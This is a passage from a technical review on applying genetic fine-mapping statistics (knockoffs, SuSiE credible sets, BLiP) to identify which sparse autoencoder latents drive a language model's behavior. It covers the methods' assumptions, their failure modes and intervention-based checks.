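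Grouping helps less when the groups are correlated with each other. Dai and Barber set each block of S to the matching block of Σ times a factor shared by all groups. Suppose two pairs of latents have correlations of 0.95 within each pair and 0.8 between latents in different pairs. The largest allowed factor is about 0.36, so each latent has a correlation of 0.64 with its own knockoff. Because all groups share the factor, these two pairs would also weaken the test for every other group in the dictionary.

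Chu and colleagues remove this restriction by optimizing every entry within the blocks. They compare three criteria with the common-factor method, which they call eSDP. The times below are averages for 1,000 variables across five types of correlation matrix.

| Construction | How it chooses S | Time |
|---|---|---|
| eSDP | Multiplies each group's block of Σ by one common factor | 3 to 4 seconds |
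| SDP | Minimizes the average covariance between a group and its knockoffs | 4 minutes to 1.9 hours |
| ME (maximum entropy) | Minimizes the information that variables and knockoffs share | 19 seconds to 3 minutes |
| MVR | Makes each variable hard to reconstruct from the other variables and all the knockoffs | 34 seconds to 4 minutes |

ME, MVR, SDP and eSDP all kept the FDR at the 10% target in simulations where 50 randomly chosen variables had effects. ME and MVR generally had the most power, followed by SDP and then eSDP, so ME is a reasonable default.

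Their groups came from average-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merged the most similar groups until the average correlation between groups fell below 0.5. Clustering latents this way would put near-duplicates together but leave most split or absorbed latents apart, since these are nearly uncorrelated on ordinary text. Testing them separately loses little power, because each carries its own information, but one underlying feature could then count as several findings.

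Putting exact duplicates in different groups is a worse mistake, because both groups can then be null even though one of the duplicates drives the behavior.

### The minimum number of findings

Knockoff+ can't report a short list at a strict target. The numerator of its estimated false share is at least 1, and the denominator is the number of groups with high enough scores, so at q = 0.1 it reports either at least ten groups or none. If one group has an equally large negative score, the minimum rises to 20.

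Sesia, Katsevich and colleagues (2020) report in *Multi-resolution localization of causal variants across the genome* that a standard analysis of glaucoma in 350,000 people found five associated regions, while their knockoff method found none at q = 0.1. They suggest that the minimum may explain this.

A behavior that depends on three latents would cause the same problem, no matter how strong the effects were or how many prompts the researcher used. Raising q to 0.2 lowers the minimum to five groups, and reporting only three would require q to be at least one third. Dropping the 1 from the numerator also allows shorter lists, but it gives up the proven limit on the FDR.

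Generating several knockoffs of each variable is a better solution. Chu and colleagues use five. A null group beats all five of its copies only one time in six, so each false win should come with about five losses. The estimated false share becomes

(1 + losses) / (5 × wins)

counting only groups with scores beyond the threshold. At q = 0.1, two wins are then enough.

The five copies must also be distinguishable from one another, which tightens the constraint from 2Σ − S ⪰ 0 to 1.2Σ − S ⪰ 0. For single-variable knockoffs of the two latents with a correlation of 0.95, this lowers s from 0.10 to 0.06. The group version needs no such reduction when the pair is independent of the other latents, since S = Σ still satisfies the constraint. However, the FDR is an average over repeated studies, so it provides little information about whether either group on a list of two is correct.

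### A test on Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar's sentiment study used a dictionary of 32,768 latents for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The outcome was whether a human had labeled each of 4,096 sentences from movie reviews positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, generated one Gaussian knockoff for each, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to all 1,024 columns. At q = 0.1, knockoff+ selected 129 latents.

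The paper concludes that about 25% of the examined latents carry genuine information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious. The claim about the other 75% doesn't follow, because knockoffs limit false findings but not missed ones, and they could easily miss a latent that has a close duplicate among the 512. The paper also suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 findings are false. The guarantee limits the average share of false findings over repeated studies, so the share in this list could be higher.

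Enkhbayar presents two further results as support. First, the average score of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rest, and the paper describes a ratio of 2 to 3 as meaningful. But the procedure selects latents for their high scores, and taking the top quarter of normally distributed noise would also give a ratio of about 2. Second, the paper interprets the most negative scores as a sign that those latents are misleading. But half of all null latents with non-zero scores should have negative scores by chance, and a new set of random knockoffs could well change which latents those are.

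The limit on the FDR depends on the swap condition, which these Gaussian knockoffs clearly violate. One of the highest-scoring latents, 26371, was active on only 5% of the sentences, so its column is almost entirely zeros. A Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so swapping the two columns would visibly change the data.

Gaussian knockoffs like these are called second-order because they match only the means and covariances. Chu and colleagues argue that this matters little if the importance scores also depend only on means and covariances. One of their simulations used Gaussian knockoffs for real genetic variants, which take only the values 0, 1 and 2, and the FDR stayed below its target. Some of those columns may have been mostly zeros too, since a variant at their rarity limit of 1% is absent in about 98% of people. However, the simulated outcome was linear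 and the score came from an ordinary lasso, whereas Enkhbayar's logistic regression depends on more than the covariances.

Gaussian knockoffs can lead the procedure to select a null latent. Suppose latent A has an activation of 1 or 3 when it fires, and latent B has an activation of 1 when A fires and 0 otherwise. The outcome is 0, 2 or 3 when A is 0, 1 or 3, respectively. B is null because A alone determines the outcome, but a linear model fits the data perfectly with coefficients of 0.5 on A and 1.5 on B. A valid knockoff of B would have to fire exactly when A does, so it would be identical to B, and B's score would be zero. A Gaussian knockoff matches only B's correlation with A, so it predicts the outcome less well than B does. The procedure would therefore tend to select B, and more data would make this mistake more likely.

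*GRIP2* (2026) describes a possible improvement for variables that are discrete or far from normal. The method uses ranks to convert each variable to a roughly normal one, generates Gaussian knockoffs, and converts these back to the variable's original distribution. For a latent, this would restore about the right share of zeros. The dependence between latents would still be Gaussian, so the method may not reproduce a rule such as "B fires whenever A does". A researcher can check any construction by swapping some latents with their knockoffs in half of the rows and training a classifier to recognize those rows. If the classifier does better than chance on new rows, the swap condition doesn't hold.

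Choosing the 512 most active latents doesn't use the sentiment labels, so it doesn't bias the test toward false findings. But it leaves out more than 98% of the dictionary. Seven of the ten highest-scoring latents were active on more than half of the sentences. A latent that fires rarely would need very high activations to be included, so an absorbing latent that fires on a single word would probably be left out.

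The restriction also changes the hypothesis. The test now shows whether a latent adds information beyond the other 511, so a selected latent may only be a proxy for one that was left out. Sesia and colleagues have the same problem in genetics. Their method can narrow down the location of an effect but can't identify a causal variant that the study didn't measure.

**Near-duplicates.** Enkhbayar used a single s for all 512 latents, equal to twice the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix and capped at 0.95. Enkhbayar first added 0.002 to every variance for numerical stability, so s could not fall below 0.004. One exactly duplicated pair would lower s to 0.004. Any latent with a variance of 1 would then have a correlation of about 0.996 with its knockoff, even if that latent had no duplicate.

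Another weakness is that the construction centers the activations but does not standardize them. The smallest eigenvalue can't exceed the smallest variance of any latent. If one latent had a variance of 0.05, s could be at most about 0.10, and a latent with a variance of 1 would have a correlation of at least 0.90 with its knockoff. Standardizing the activations would remove this problem, and grouping the near-duplicates would largely remove the first. Enkhbayar suggests testing groups first as future work.

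The paper's title is a question about which latents are real, and its text describes the selected ones as genuine computational patterns. But the outcome in the test was the sentiment label that people had given each sentence. Pythia-70M did not have to judge sentiment, and the test did not depend on any text it generated.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) uses sentiment to distinguish latents that predict a property from latents that drive the model's own decision. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected latents may not be causally important. Guo and colleagues also cite the study as an example of controlling error without testing the effect of an intervention. Using the model's output as the outcome would bring the test closer to the claim, but the test would still measure conditional dependence rather than causal effect.

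### Letting the data choose the group size

Knockoffs require the researcher to choose the groups of latents before looking at the outcome. The researcher can base the groups on correlations, decoder directions or joint firing, but can use a probe trained on the outcome only if it comes from separate prompts. Group size is hard to choose in advance because the best size depends on the strength of the effect. Strong effects may allow the researcher to separate latents that would be indistinguishable if the effects were weak.

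Sesia and colleagues address this by testing groups of several sizes. Their method, KnockoffZoom, arranges genetic variants in a tree according to their correlations and cuts the tree at seven heights. This gives seven sets of groups, from wide segments down to single variants, and each small group lies inside a larger one. It generates separate knockoffs and controls the FDR at each level. In a study of height, the method yielded 3,284 findings at the widest level and 173 at the level of single variants.

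A researcher could do the same with latents, reporting a single latent where the evidence is strong enough and a large cluster where it is weaker. However, the FDR guarantee applies to each level of grouping separately. Sesia and colleagues also count only the most specific finding in each region, but the FDR of those findings has no proven limit. Sometimes a small group passes while the larger group containing it does not. A version of the method that prevents such contradictions has somewhat less power.

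The knockoffs are also random, so a second run can give a different list. Repeating the analysis with new knockoffs would show which findings are stable, but Sesia and colleagues were unsure how best to combine the lists while still controlling the FDR.

Bayesian linear programming (BLiP) can choose from many more groups, because they don't have to fit into one tree. *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming* describes it as a way of processing a posterior distribution from any Bayesian method, including SuSiE. For each candidate group G, the researcher computes p_G, the posterior probability that the group contains at least one effect variable. BLiP then chooses the groups that maximize

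sum of p_G / |G| over the chosen groups

where |G| is the number of members. Dividing by the size rewards precision, so finding a pair is worth half as much as finding a single variable. The chosen groups can't overlap, and the average of 1 − p_G over them can't exceed q.

In the earlier example, latents P, Q and R had posterior probabilities of 0.704, 0.243 and 0.053 for one effect. If this is the only effect and q = 0.1, P's probability is too low to report it alone. The pair {P, Q} has a probability of 0.947 and a value of 0.947/2 = 0.47, while {P, Q, R} has a value of only 0.33. BLiP therefore reports the pair.

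Now suppose the behavior also depends on two other latents, each with a probability of 0.999. If BLiP reports these two and P alone, the average chance of error is (0.296 + 0.001 + 0.001)/3 = 0.099, which meets the target. P alone is worth 0.70, more than the pair of P and Q, so BLiP drops Q. A reader would again see a single name, with only a 70% probability of being right, because the two unrelated findings bring the average error below the target.

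A researcher can avoid this with BLiP's local FDR option, which requires every reported group to have a probability of at least 1 − q. It keeps {P, Q} whatever else is on the list. This option is better for attribution because readers are likely to rely on one named latent or group rather than the whole list.

BLiP has no minimum number of findings, and according to its paper, it increased power by 30% to 120% in existing analyses of genetic and astronomical data. But its error control depends on the posterior being correct. If the model behind the posterior is wrong about how the outcome depends on the latents, p_G can be wrong.

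### A selected group and a credible set

In an ordinary linear model where no latent is an exact function of the others, a selected group and a credible set make the same basic claim, that at least one member has a non-zero coefficient. They differ in how they express doubt and in what they assume:

| | Group selected by knockoff+ | Credible set from SuSiE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | Limit on the average false share over repeated studies | Probability that this set contains an effect variable |
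| Main assumption | The researcher knows how the latents vary together | The outcome follows a linear model with few effects |
| Who or what determines the members | The researcher, before looking at the outcome | The evidence about the outcome |
| Information about individual members | None | A PIP for each |
| Fewest findings at a 10% target | Ten, or two with five copies | One |

A group selected at q = 0.1 therefore doesn't necessarily have a 90% probability of containing an effect. In a list of 20 groups, the strongest might be almost certain to contain one, while the weakest might be doubtful. When there are many findings, Sesia and colleagues estimate a local FDR for each one, which comes closer to the probability that a credible set provides.

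Sesia and colleagues also compared the two approaches in simulations with 2,500 causal variants, after tuning SuSiE to a similar error rate. The two performed comparably, but KnockoffZoom sometimes grouped variants that were less correlated with one another because it had to use predefined segments.

Credible sets are more practical for a behavior that seems to depend on a few latents. Knockoffs are better suited to a broad property like sentiment, which may involve dozens of groups, or to an outcome that is unlikely to follow a linear model. In principle, knockoffs also suit language models well, because a researcher can run the model on as much unlabeled text as necessary to learn how its latents vary together. The text has to resemble the prompts in the study, and the knockoff generator has to be able to reproduce sparse activations, which the Gaussian generator that Enkhbayar used cannot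 do.

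## Where the assumptions of fine-mapping fail for latents

Credible sets work well in genetics partly because a variant has a fixed position on a chromosome, is inherited at conception, and has a small effect on most traits. Latents differ on all three points. Some differences only make a credible set harder to interpret, but others can produce a wrong set with a PIP close to 1.

| Assumption | In genetics | For latents |
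|---|---|---|
| The true cause is on the list | Usually | Often not, or several latents share it |
| The list is fixed | Yes | No, it changes with each training run |
| Correlations carry over | Roughly, within one population | Only to very similar prompts |
| Nothing else drives both the variables and the outcome | Mostly, after adjusting for ancestry | No, the text drives both |
| Effects add up | Roughly, because they are small | Often not |
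| Samples are independent | Except for relatives | Except for tokens from one document or prompts from one template |

### The cause is on the list

Genetic studies measure some variants directly and infer many others from them, a step called imputation. So if the causal variant is common and the population is well studied, that variant is usually among the candidates.

This can fail when geneticists combine studies that measured different variants. *FINEMAP-miss* (Kartau and Pirinen, 2025) simulated this by deleting some studies' data for 20% of the variants. The variants with real effects had data from only one study. FINEMAP, a standard fine-mapping program, then gave many variants PIPs that were far too high.

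Fine-mapping can favor the wrong variant when the causal one has missing data. Suppose the causal variant would have a z-score of 10 in the full sample, but only half the people have data for it. Its z-score falls to about 7.1. A neighbor with complete data and a correlation of 0.95 has a z-score of 9.5, so the neighbor gets nearly all the probability. Dropping the incomplete variants doesn't necessarily help, because the causal variant may be one of them. *Fine-mapping a genome-wide meta-analysis of 98,374 migraine cases* kept only variants available in all three of its cohorts, which cut the number of common variants per region by 19% on average.

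A researcher with the model can compute every latent's activation on every prompt, so gaps like these are avoidable. A feature missing from the dictionary is a harder problem. Suppose the output depends on one such feature, and two latents each correlate with it at 0.8, with independent errors. A regression on the two latents gives each about half of the feature's effect. With enough prompts, SuSiE would return two credible sets of one latent each, both with PIPs near 1. Both latents do have nonzero coefficients in the regression, but the model uses one feature, and neither latent is that feature. A third such latent would produce a third set.

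More data can increase confidence in such errors. Kartau and Pirinen also ran FINEMAP after filling the gaps with imputed results. When the one causal variant was hard to impute, the highest PIP of any other variant averaged 0.05 with 200,000 people from two studies, but 0.41 with a million people from ten. Their method, which models the gaps directly, kept that average at 0.04 in the larger sample. Prompts are much easier to collect than data from people, so attribution studies could easily reach sample sizes at which small flaws in the statistical model matter.

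### "Or" and "and"

A credible set {P, Q} means that P or Q has an effect, but when a general latent and its absorbing latents share a feature, each carries part of it.

In a hypothetical set of 400 prompts, half are about S-words. The general latent fires on 45% of the prompts and an absorbing latent fires on another 5%. The outcome rises by 1 whenever either fires, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After SuSiE accounts for the other latent, the z-score is about 10 for the general latent and about 4.4 for the absorbing latent.

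Given a list of 20 candidates, SuSiE should return two credible sets with one latent each. This "and" claim is correct, but the output doesn't show that the two latents share a feature. If the list contains all 16,000 latents in the dictionary, the absorbing latent's PIP drops to about 9% (with the same prior as in the earlier example), so SuSiE would report only the general latent.

Suppose ten absorbing latents divide that 5%, so that each fires on two prompts. Their z-scores are then about 1.4, too low to identify them even from a short list of candidates. The general latent still has a PIP near 1, and a reader would not learn that ten other latents do the same job on a tenth of the S-words.

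SuSiE is unlikely to put the general latent and an absorbing latent in the same credible set. It groups variables that could explain the same variation in the outcome, and these two explain the outcome on different prompts. They might share a set if the evidence were too weak to locate either effect, but that set would also contain many unrelated latents.

The purity filter would reject any set containing both latents, because their correlation is only −0.21 in this sample and −0.015 on ordinary text. The filter makes sense in genetics, where two variants with almost no correlation can't be proxies for each other. For latents, it would also discard a correct group that a researcher had assembled using the latents' shared probe direction.

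If the sample is restricted to S-words, the two latents have a correlation of −1 and easily pass the filter, but the feature itself never varies. If both latents contribute equally, the outcome doesn't vary with them either, and SuSiE finds nothing. If the absorbing latent contributes slightly more, the data are equally consistent with that latent raising the outcome and with the general latent lowering it. SuSiE would then return both in one credible set, with PIPs of 0.5 and a purity of 1, the maximum. Both latents contribute to the outcome, but the set would naturally be read as meaning that only one does.

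One possible fix is to add the shared quantity as a candidate. For each prompt, the researcher sums the active latents' contributions to the probe's direction and enters the total as another column. In the sample of 400 prompts, this total has a z-score of 10 on its own, compared with 9.0 for the general latent, so SuSiE would give the total several thousand times as much weight. The researcher could then report that the output depends on the S direction and list the latents that contribute to it.

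The probe's output on the activation can be added as another candidate. If it predicts the outcome better than the latents' total does, the dictionary has probably missed part of the feature. Both the total and the probe's output require a labeled concept, and the probe must be trained on separate prompts.

### The list of variables is fixed

Training an SAE a second time can produce different latents, whereas two laboratories that sequence the same person should find the same variants. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the activations of GPT-2's layer 7. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. Every run used the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting values differed.

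They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if some latent there had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. Its reappearance probability is then

p̂ = (number of other runs with a match) / 95

This gives the average of about 0.75 mentioned earlier. They called a latent stable if p̂ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. Roughly half of the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable.

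Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, but this difference doesn't explain why unstable latents contributed less to reconstruction and prediction. They still contributed less when the researchers zeroed four unstable latents for every stable one. However, these contributions are averages over all text, so a latent that determines the model's answer on one rare word would barely affect them.

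Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned a substring more often than those of stable latents (39% vs. 11%), while descriptions of stable latents were much more likely to mention phrases. From the descriptions alone, GPT-5 correctly classified 88% of a balanced test set as stable or unstable. One unstable latent responded to words that begin with "Tor", while a stable one responded to words that begin with L. This suggests that a general first-letter latent may recur across runs when latents for particular words or fragments do not, but the study did not test absorption.

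A convincing description doesn't show that a latent will recur. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of those latents were stable, yet many had descriptions that predicted their activations well.

#### Stability depends on the SAE design

The share of unstable latents leveled off at about 8% as training approached 10 billion tokens, so longer training doesn't eliminate them. The SAE's design matters more. In the table, explained variance is the share of variation in the model's activations that the reconstruction captures. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

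| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of activations | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable design had the worst reconstruction. Stability also isn't evidence that latents match the model's features, because a penalty on the sum of activations rewards absorption, so every run may learn similar absorbing latents. In the TopK design, lowering the number of active latents from 80 to 32 cut the share of unstable latents from 11.8% to 5.3%. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments suggest that allowing too few active latents mixes features.

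#### Reporting a subspace

An unstable latent may still lie in a subspace that other runs also learn. Suppose one run learns three perpendicular directions, and another learns a latent that is an equal mixture of them. This latent lies entirely in the three-dimensional subspace they span, but its cosine similarity with each direction is only 0.58, which is too low to count as a match under the matching rule.

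Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in GPT-2, the main directions among one run's unstable latents captured the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as its own. They also trained a classifier to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions. It worked about as well on another run as on the run it was trained on, though its F1 score was only around 0.7.

They then tested the explanation on artificial activations, each made by adding up eight of 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions were generic, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly, but the runs agreed on the plane more closely than chance would predict. This shows that crowding into a small subspace can cause instability but, as the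 researchers note, doesn't prove that crowding explains every unstable latent in a real model.

A subspace could be a better unit to report than a latent, but only if it is small. The subspace that GPT-2's unstable latents share is too large, because even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside it. Three latents from a credible set would span only three of 768 dimensions, and a random direction would have only 0.4% of its squared length there. If the corresponding latents from other runs lay mostly in that smaller subspace, this would be good evidence that the runs had found the same thing.

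A subspace has no top examples and no activation of its own, so it is harder to label and interpret than a latent. It seems worth reporting only when the span of the latents recurs but the individual latents don't. If a latent recurs, its label and how often it recurs are more useful.

#### Checking other runs

The simplest safeguard is to train a few more SAEs and report how many contain a match for each member of the credible set. A few runs provide only limited evidence, because even if four extra runs all contain a match, the true probability of reappearance could plausibly be as low as 47%.

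Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the new dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. On SAEBench, it did slightly better on two measures, including the accuracy of the best single latent as a classifier (0.673 versus 0.656), and slightly worse on two others. Some latents became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests the less stable directions help with reconstruction. A researcher could run SuSiE on such a dictionary, but selecting for reproducibility might remove a latent that matters on only a few words.

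### Correlations carry over

Zou and colleagues measured the harm from combining one group's z-scores with another group's correlations, in simulations with 50,000 people. With correlations from the same people, the coverage of 95% credible sets was close to the target. With correlations from 500 or 1,000 other people from the same population, coverage fell below the target, and results were worse with 500 than with 1,000.

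A single error can create a false finding. In one simulation with 1,002 variants, only one variant had an effect. The researchers coded another variant in opposite ways in the two samples, which reversed its correlations with its neighbors. SuSiE found the real effect, but it also reported a second credible set containing the miscoded variant, which had a PIP of 1.00. Correcting the coding removed the false set.

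The same would happen with latents if a researcher took z-scores from a set of prompts but correlations from general text. Suppose only latent P has an effect, its z-score is 10, and its correlation with latent Q is 0.9 on the prompts. Q's z-score should then be about 9. If their correlation on general text is 0.3, SuSiE would calculate that P's effect accounts for only 3 of the 9. It would attribute the remaining 6 to a second effect and report Q separately with a high PIP.

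Zou and colleagues check for this by predicting each z-score from the others. For two variables with correlation r, the standardized difference is

t = (z_Q − r z_P) / √(1 − r²)

In the example, t is 6.3 with the wrong correlation and 0 with the right one. But t would also be 6.3 if the correlation really were 0.3 and Q had its own effect. The check is most useful in genetics because variants usually have highly correlated neighbors, whose z-scores should agree closely. It could raise many false alarms for latents without such neighbors.

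A fallback is to limit SuSiE to one effect, which removes its need for correlations. *Integrating multi-omics and multi-context QTL data with GWAS reveals the genetic architecture* uses this option wherever the check finds a mismatch. In the example, it would correctly give almost all the probability to P, but it would miss a second effect if there were one.

Researchers who study latents rarely need the fallback, because they can compute the correlations on the same prompts as the z-scores. Deciding whether to combine different kinds of prompts is harder. *Systematic benchmarking of multi-ancestry fine-mapping under variant heterogeneity and LD mismatch* (Chen, Paschou and Gao, 2026) studied the genetic equivalent by simulating two populations with different correlations between variants.

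Three SuSiE-based methods that kept each population's correlations separate had coverage of 0.93 to 0.94, while two that merged the populations' results and correlations before fine-mapping had coverage of 0.62 and 0.29. Merging the correlations may not have been the only cause, since each causal variant had a 50% chance of affecting only one population. But prompts may also differ both in how latents correlate and in which latents affect the output. For example, a latent may affect the output in a chat but not in code.

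Differences between prompts can also help. If P and Q always fire together in chats but often fire separately in code, researchers can use the code prompts to tell which of them matters. In genetics, Chen and colleagues found that modeling two populations together detected 23% of the causal variants the populations shared, compared with 12% when analyzing each population separately and then combining the results (both at a 5% FDR). A researcher who can write new prompts can also look for text that activates only P or only Q. This works only if the latent has the same effect in the new text.

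### Nothing else drives both the variables and the outcome

Chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a variant a child inherits, and a disease can't change the variants a person was born with. The main complication is ancestry, because groups with different ancestors can differ in their variants and their living conditions. Geneticists adjust for this. Chen and colleagues, for example, included 16 summary measures of ancestry, along with age and sex, in their analysis of real data.

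The text of a prompt determines every latent's activation, so activations aren't randomly assigned to prompts. The text also affects the output by routes that bypass the listed latents, such as attention to earlier words. Anything about the text that affects both a latent's activation and the output by one of these routes is a confounder.

For example, suppose half of 1,000 prompts are medical, and a latent fires on 80% of the medical prompts and 10% of the others. The outcome is higher on medical prompts by one standard deviation of the noise, for reasons unrelated to the latent. The latent's expected z-score is zero within either group of prompts, but its z-score across all 1,000 would be about 10. SuSiE would then report the latent with a PIP near 1, unless another candidate tracks the topic better.

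Comparing prompts within groups, as Guo and colleagues did, therefore removes this source of error. Researchers can also write pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect, but changing one word usually changes many latents.

Adjusting for topic can also remove a real effect. If the model uses a latent to represent the medical topic, and that representation drives the output, the latent may hardly vary within the medical prompts. A comparison within topics would then show no effect. Observational data can't distinguish this case from one in which the latent merely accompanies the topic, but ablating the latent can.

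Latents in earlier layers can activate latents in later ones, whereas genetic variants don't activate one another. If a latent in layer 5 affects the output only by activating one in layer 10, it adds no information about the output once the later latent is known. SuSiE would tend to report only the later one, although ablating either would change the output. Using a dictionary for a single layer avoids most of this problem, but it can still occur between latents at different tokens if attention in between carries information from one to the other.

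### Effects add up

A linear model is reasonable in genetic fine-mapping because a typical variant changes a trait only slightly, and almost any smooth relationship is close to a straight line over a small enough range. In the main simulations by Zou and colleagues, the causal variants together explained 0.5% of the variation in the trait. Latents can have much larger effects, and the layers after them are nonlinear.

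Suppose two latents fire independently, each on half of the prompts. One model outputs 1 if either latent fires, and another outputs 1 only if both fire. A linear regression gives each latent a coefficient of 0.5 in both models, so SuSiE would return the same two credible sets. The average effect of ablating one latent across all prompts is also the same, −0.25. But on prompts where both latents fire, ablating one has no effect in the first model and changes the output from 1 to 0 in the second.

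A researcher can add the product of two latents' activations as another candidate. Its coefficient is −1 in the first model and 1 in the second. This is practical for a short list of 20 latents, which has 190 pairs, but less practical for 512 latents, which have more than 130,000.

Nonlinearity can also make SuSiE report a false effect. In the earlier example, where latent B fires whenever latent A does, B adds no information once A is known, but a linear model needs both to fit the outcome, so SuSiE would report B as a second effect. Giving each latent two columns, one for its activation and one for whether it fires, would let A explain the outcome alone. SuSiE would have to select each latent's two columns together, as in the adaptation for time series.

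Rare firing is a separate difficulty. In a random sample of 1,000 tokens, the average stable latent in the study by Gerasimov and colleagues would fire about four times and the average unstable one about twice, whereas a genetic variant with a frequency of 1% has about 1,000 carriers among 50,000 people. With two firings, one unusual prompt can determine the result, and the z-score may be far from normally distributed. A researcher studying rare latents has to choose prompts that activate them, which again changes the correlations and the population the claim covers.

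### Samples are independent

Relatives have similar DNA and often similar traits, so ten members of one family provide less information than ten strangers. *Robust inference with GhostKnockoffs in genome-wide association studies* (Qi, Belloy and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects knockoffs by simulating 10,000 unrelated people and, separately, 1,000 three-generation families of ten.

They compared two kinds of knockoffs. Ordinary second-order knockoffs copy each person's variants. GhostKnockoffs skip the individual data and generate copies of the z-scores:

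Z̃ = PZ + E

where Z contains the real z-scores, E is random noise, and the matrix P and the variance of E both follow from the correlations between variants. For each kind, the researchers tried scores from a plain association test and from a mixed model, which accounts for similarity between relatives.

All four combinations kept the FDR at the 10% target when people were unrelated, but only GhostKnockoffs with mixed-model z-scores did so with families. The others did worse as relatives became more similar. Ordinary knockoffs probably failed even with the mixed model because they add new random noise to each person separately. Relatives' copies then resemble each other less than their real variants do, which makes the comparison between a variant and its copy unfair.

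Tokens from the same document are related in a similar way. If a study uses m tokens from each document, the variance of a latent's estimated effect is larger than the usual formula implies by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) ρ_x ρ_y

Here ρ_x is the correlation between the latent's activations on two tokens from the same document, and ρ_y is the same correlation for the part of the outcome that the latent doesn't explain. With 50 tokens per document and both correlations at 0.3, the factor is 5.4, which makes z-scores about 2.3 times too large. About 40% of latents with no relation to the outcome would then pass a test that only 5% should pass. Among 16,000 unrelated latents, the largest z-score would rise from about 4 to about 9, and SuSiE could easily give that latent a high PIP.

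The inflation differs between latents. A latent for French text fires throughout a document, while one for commas fires only at scattered tokens. A ranking that treats tokens as independent therefore favors latents for topics and languages over those for individual words.

Prompts from the same template or excerpts from the same text can also be related. The data in Enkhbayar's sentiment study include phrases from the same review sentences, so some of the 4,096 examples probably overlap. Neither the knockoffs nor the regression in that study accounted for this.

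A mixed model that treats each document or template as a family could provide valid z-scores for either GhostKnockoffs or SuSiE. But Qi and colleagues' method also requires the correlations between z-scores to match those between the variables. That assumption is reasonable for variants because the same family relationships apply to nearly all of them. It may fail for latents because some persist through a document and others don't, so the researcher would have to compute the correlations after applying the mixed model's weights to the activations. Using one token from each independently written prompt is simpler, and for most attribution studies that simplicity is probably worth the smaller sample.

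## Checking a set by intervening on its members

Many of these problems arise because a regression uses only recorded activations. A researcher with the model can also change a latent and rerun the same prompt, which geneticists can rarely do with variants at scale. These interventions can show whether the members of a credible set affect the output and how their effects combine.

### The procedure

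Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, give a recipe for removing some latents while leaving everything else in place. To test a set of latents C while keeping only a subset K of them, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h(K) = h − (sum of z_j d_j over the latents in C but not in K)

The reconstruction error and all latents outside C stay as they were, so keeping the whole set gives the original activation exactly. Let v(K) be the model's output after this edit. The check then has five steps:

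1. Choose fresh prompts, the output to measure and the smallest change that would matter. Run the model without edits to get v(C).
2. Ablate each member alone.
3. Ablate the whole set. The drop from v(C) is the set's total effect.
4. Keep one member at a time and ablate the others.
5. Ablate random sets of latents that match the real set in activity and in the size of the edit.

In a set of two, step 4 repeats step 2, because keeping only one member is the same as ablating the other. Steps 1 to 4 cover all eight subsets of a set of three, but only 16 of the 128 subsets of a set of seven.

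Step 5 is necessary because ablating almost any active latents damages the model a little. The random latents have to be active on the same tokens as the real set. Latents drawn from the whole dictionary would usually be inactive, so ablating them would do nothing, and almost any real set would look important by comparison.

Matching the number of latents and their activations isn't enough either, because the length of the edit also depends on the angles between the latents' directions. Two latents with activations of 1 make an edit of length 1.41 if their directions are perpendicular, but 1.95 if the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Random sets therefore need somewhat higher activations to match the edit length of a set of near-duplicates. If the real set were no different from 99 well-matched random sets, it would have a larger effect than all of them only about 1% of the time.

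### What each pattern implies

Suppose a set has three members, P, Q and R. In the first four rows below, ablating all three lowers the output by 1. The third column compares keeping one member with keeping none.

| Ablating one member | Ablating all three | Keeping only one | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only P matters, and its loss costs 1 | Costs 1 | P alone restores the output | P has the effect |
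| Each loss costs about a third | Costs 1 | Each restores about a third | The effects add up |
| No change | Costs 1 | Any one restores the output | Any one is enough |
| Each loss costs 1 | Costs 1 | None restores anything | All three are necessary |
| No change | No change | No change | No sign of an effect on these prompts |
| Large changes | Little change | Large changes | The members offset one another |

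If the results match the fifth row, or the total effect is no larger than that of the random sets, the researcher shouldn't claim that the members of the credible set drive the behavior. The set may still correctly reflect conditional dependence.

Some sets have to be tested by ablating pairs of latents as well as single ones. Suppose the output requires P or Q, and also requires R or S. Ablating all four latents removes the output, but ablating any one of them changes nothing, and keeping only one doesn't restore the output. The researcher has to ablate pairs to find that losing both P and Q, or both R and S, is enough to remove it.

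These comparisons should be made prompt by prompt, because averages can hide the pattern. A general latent might carry a feature on 90% of prompts and an absorbing latent on the other 10%. Only one of them matters on each prompt, but their average effects would be 0.9 and 0.1, which looks like both latents contributing unequally to every answer.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution about large effects from ablating a single latent. Suppose one latent adds p + q to the activation and another adds p − q, where p and q are two directions. Together they add 2p because q cancels. Ablating the first latent leaves p − q, which introduces a −q component that their sum didn't have. If the output rises by 0.1 per unit of p and 5 per unit of q, ablating the first latent changes it by −5.1 and ablating the second changes it by +4.9, but ablating both changes it by only −0.2.

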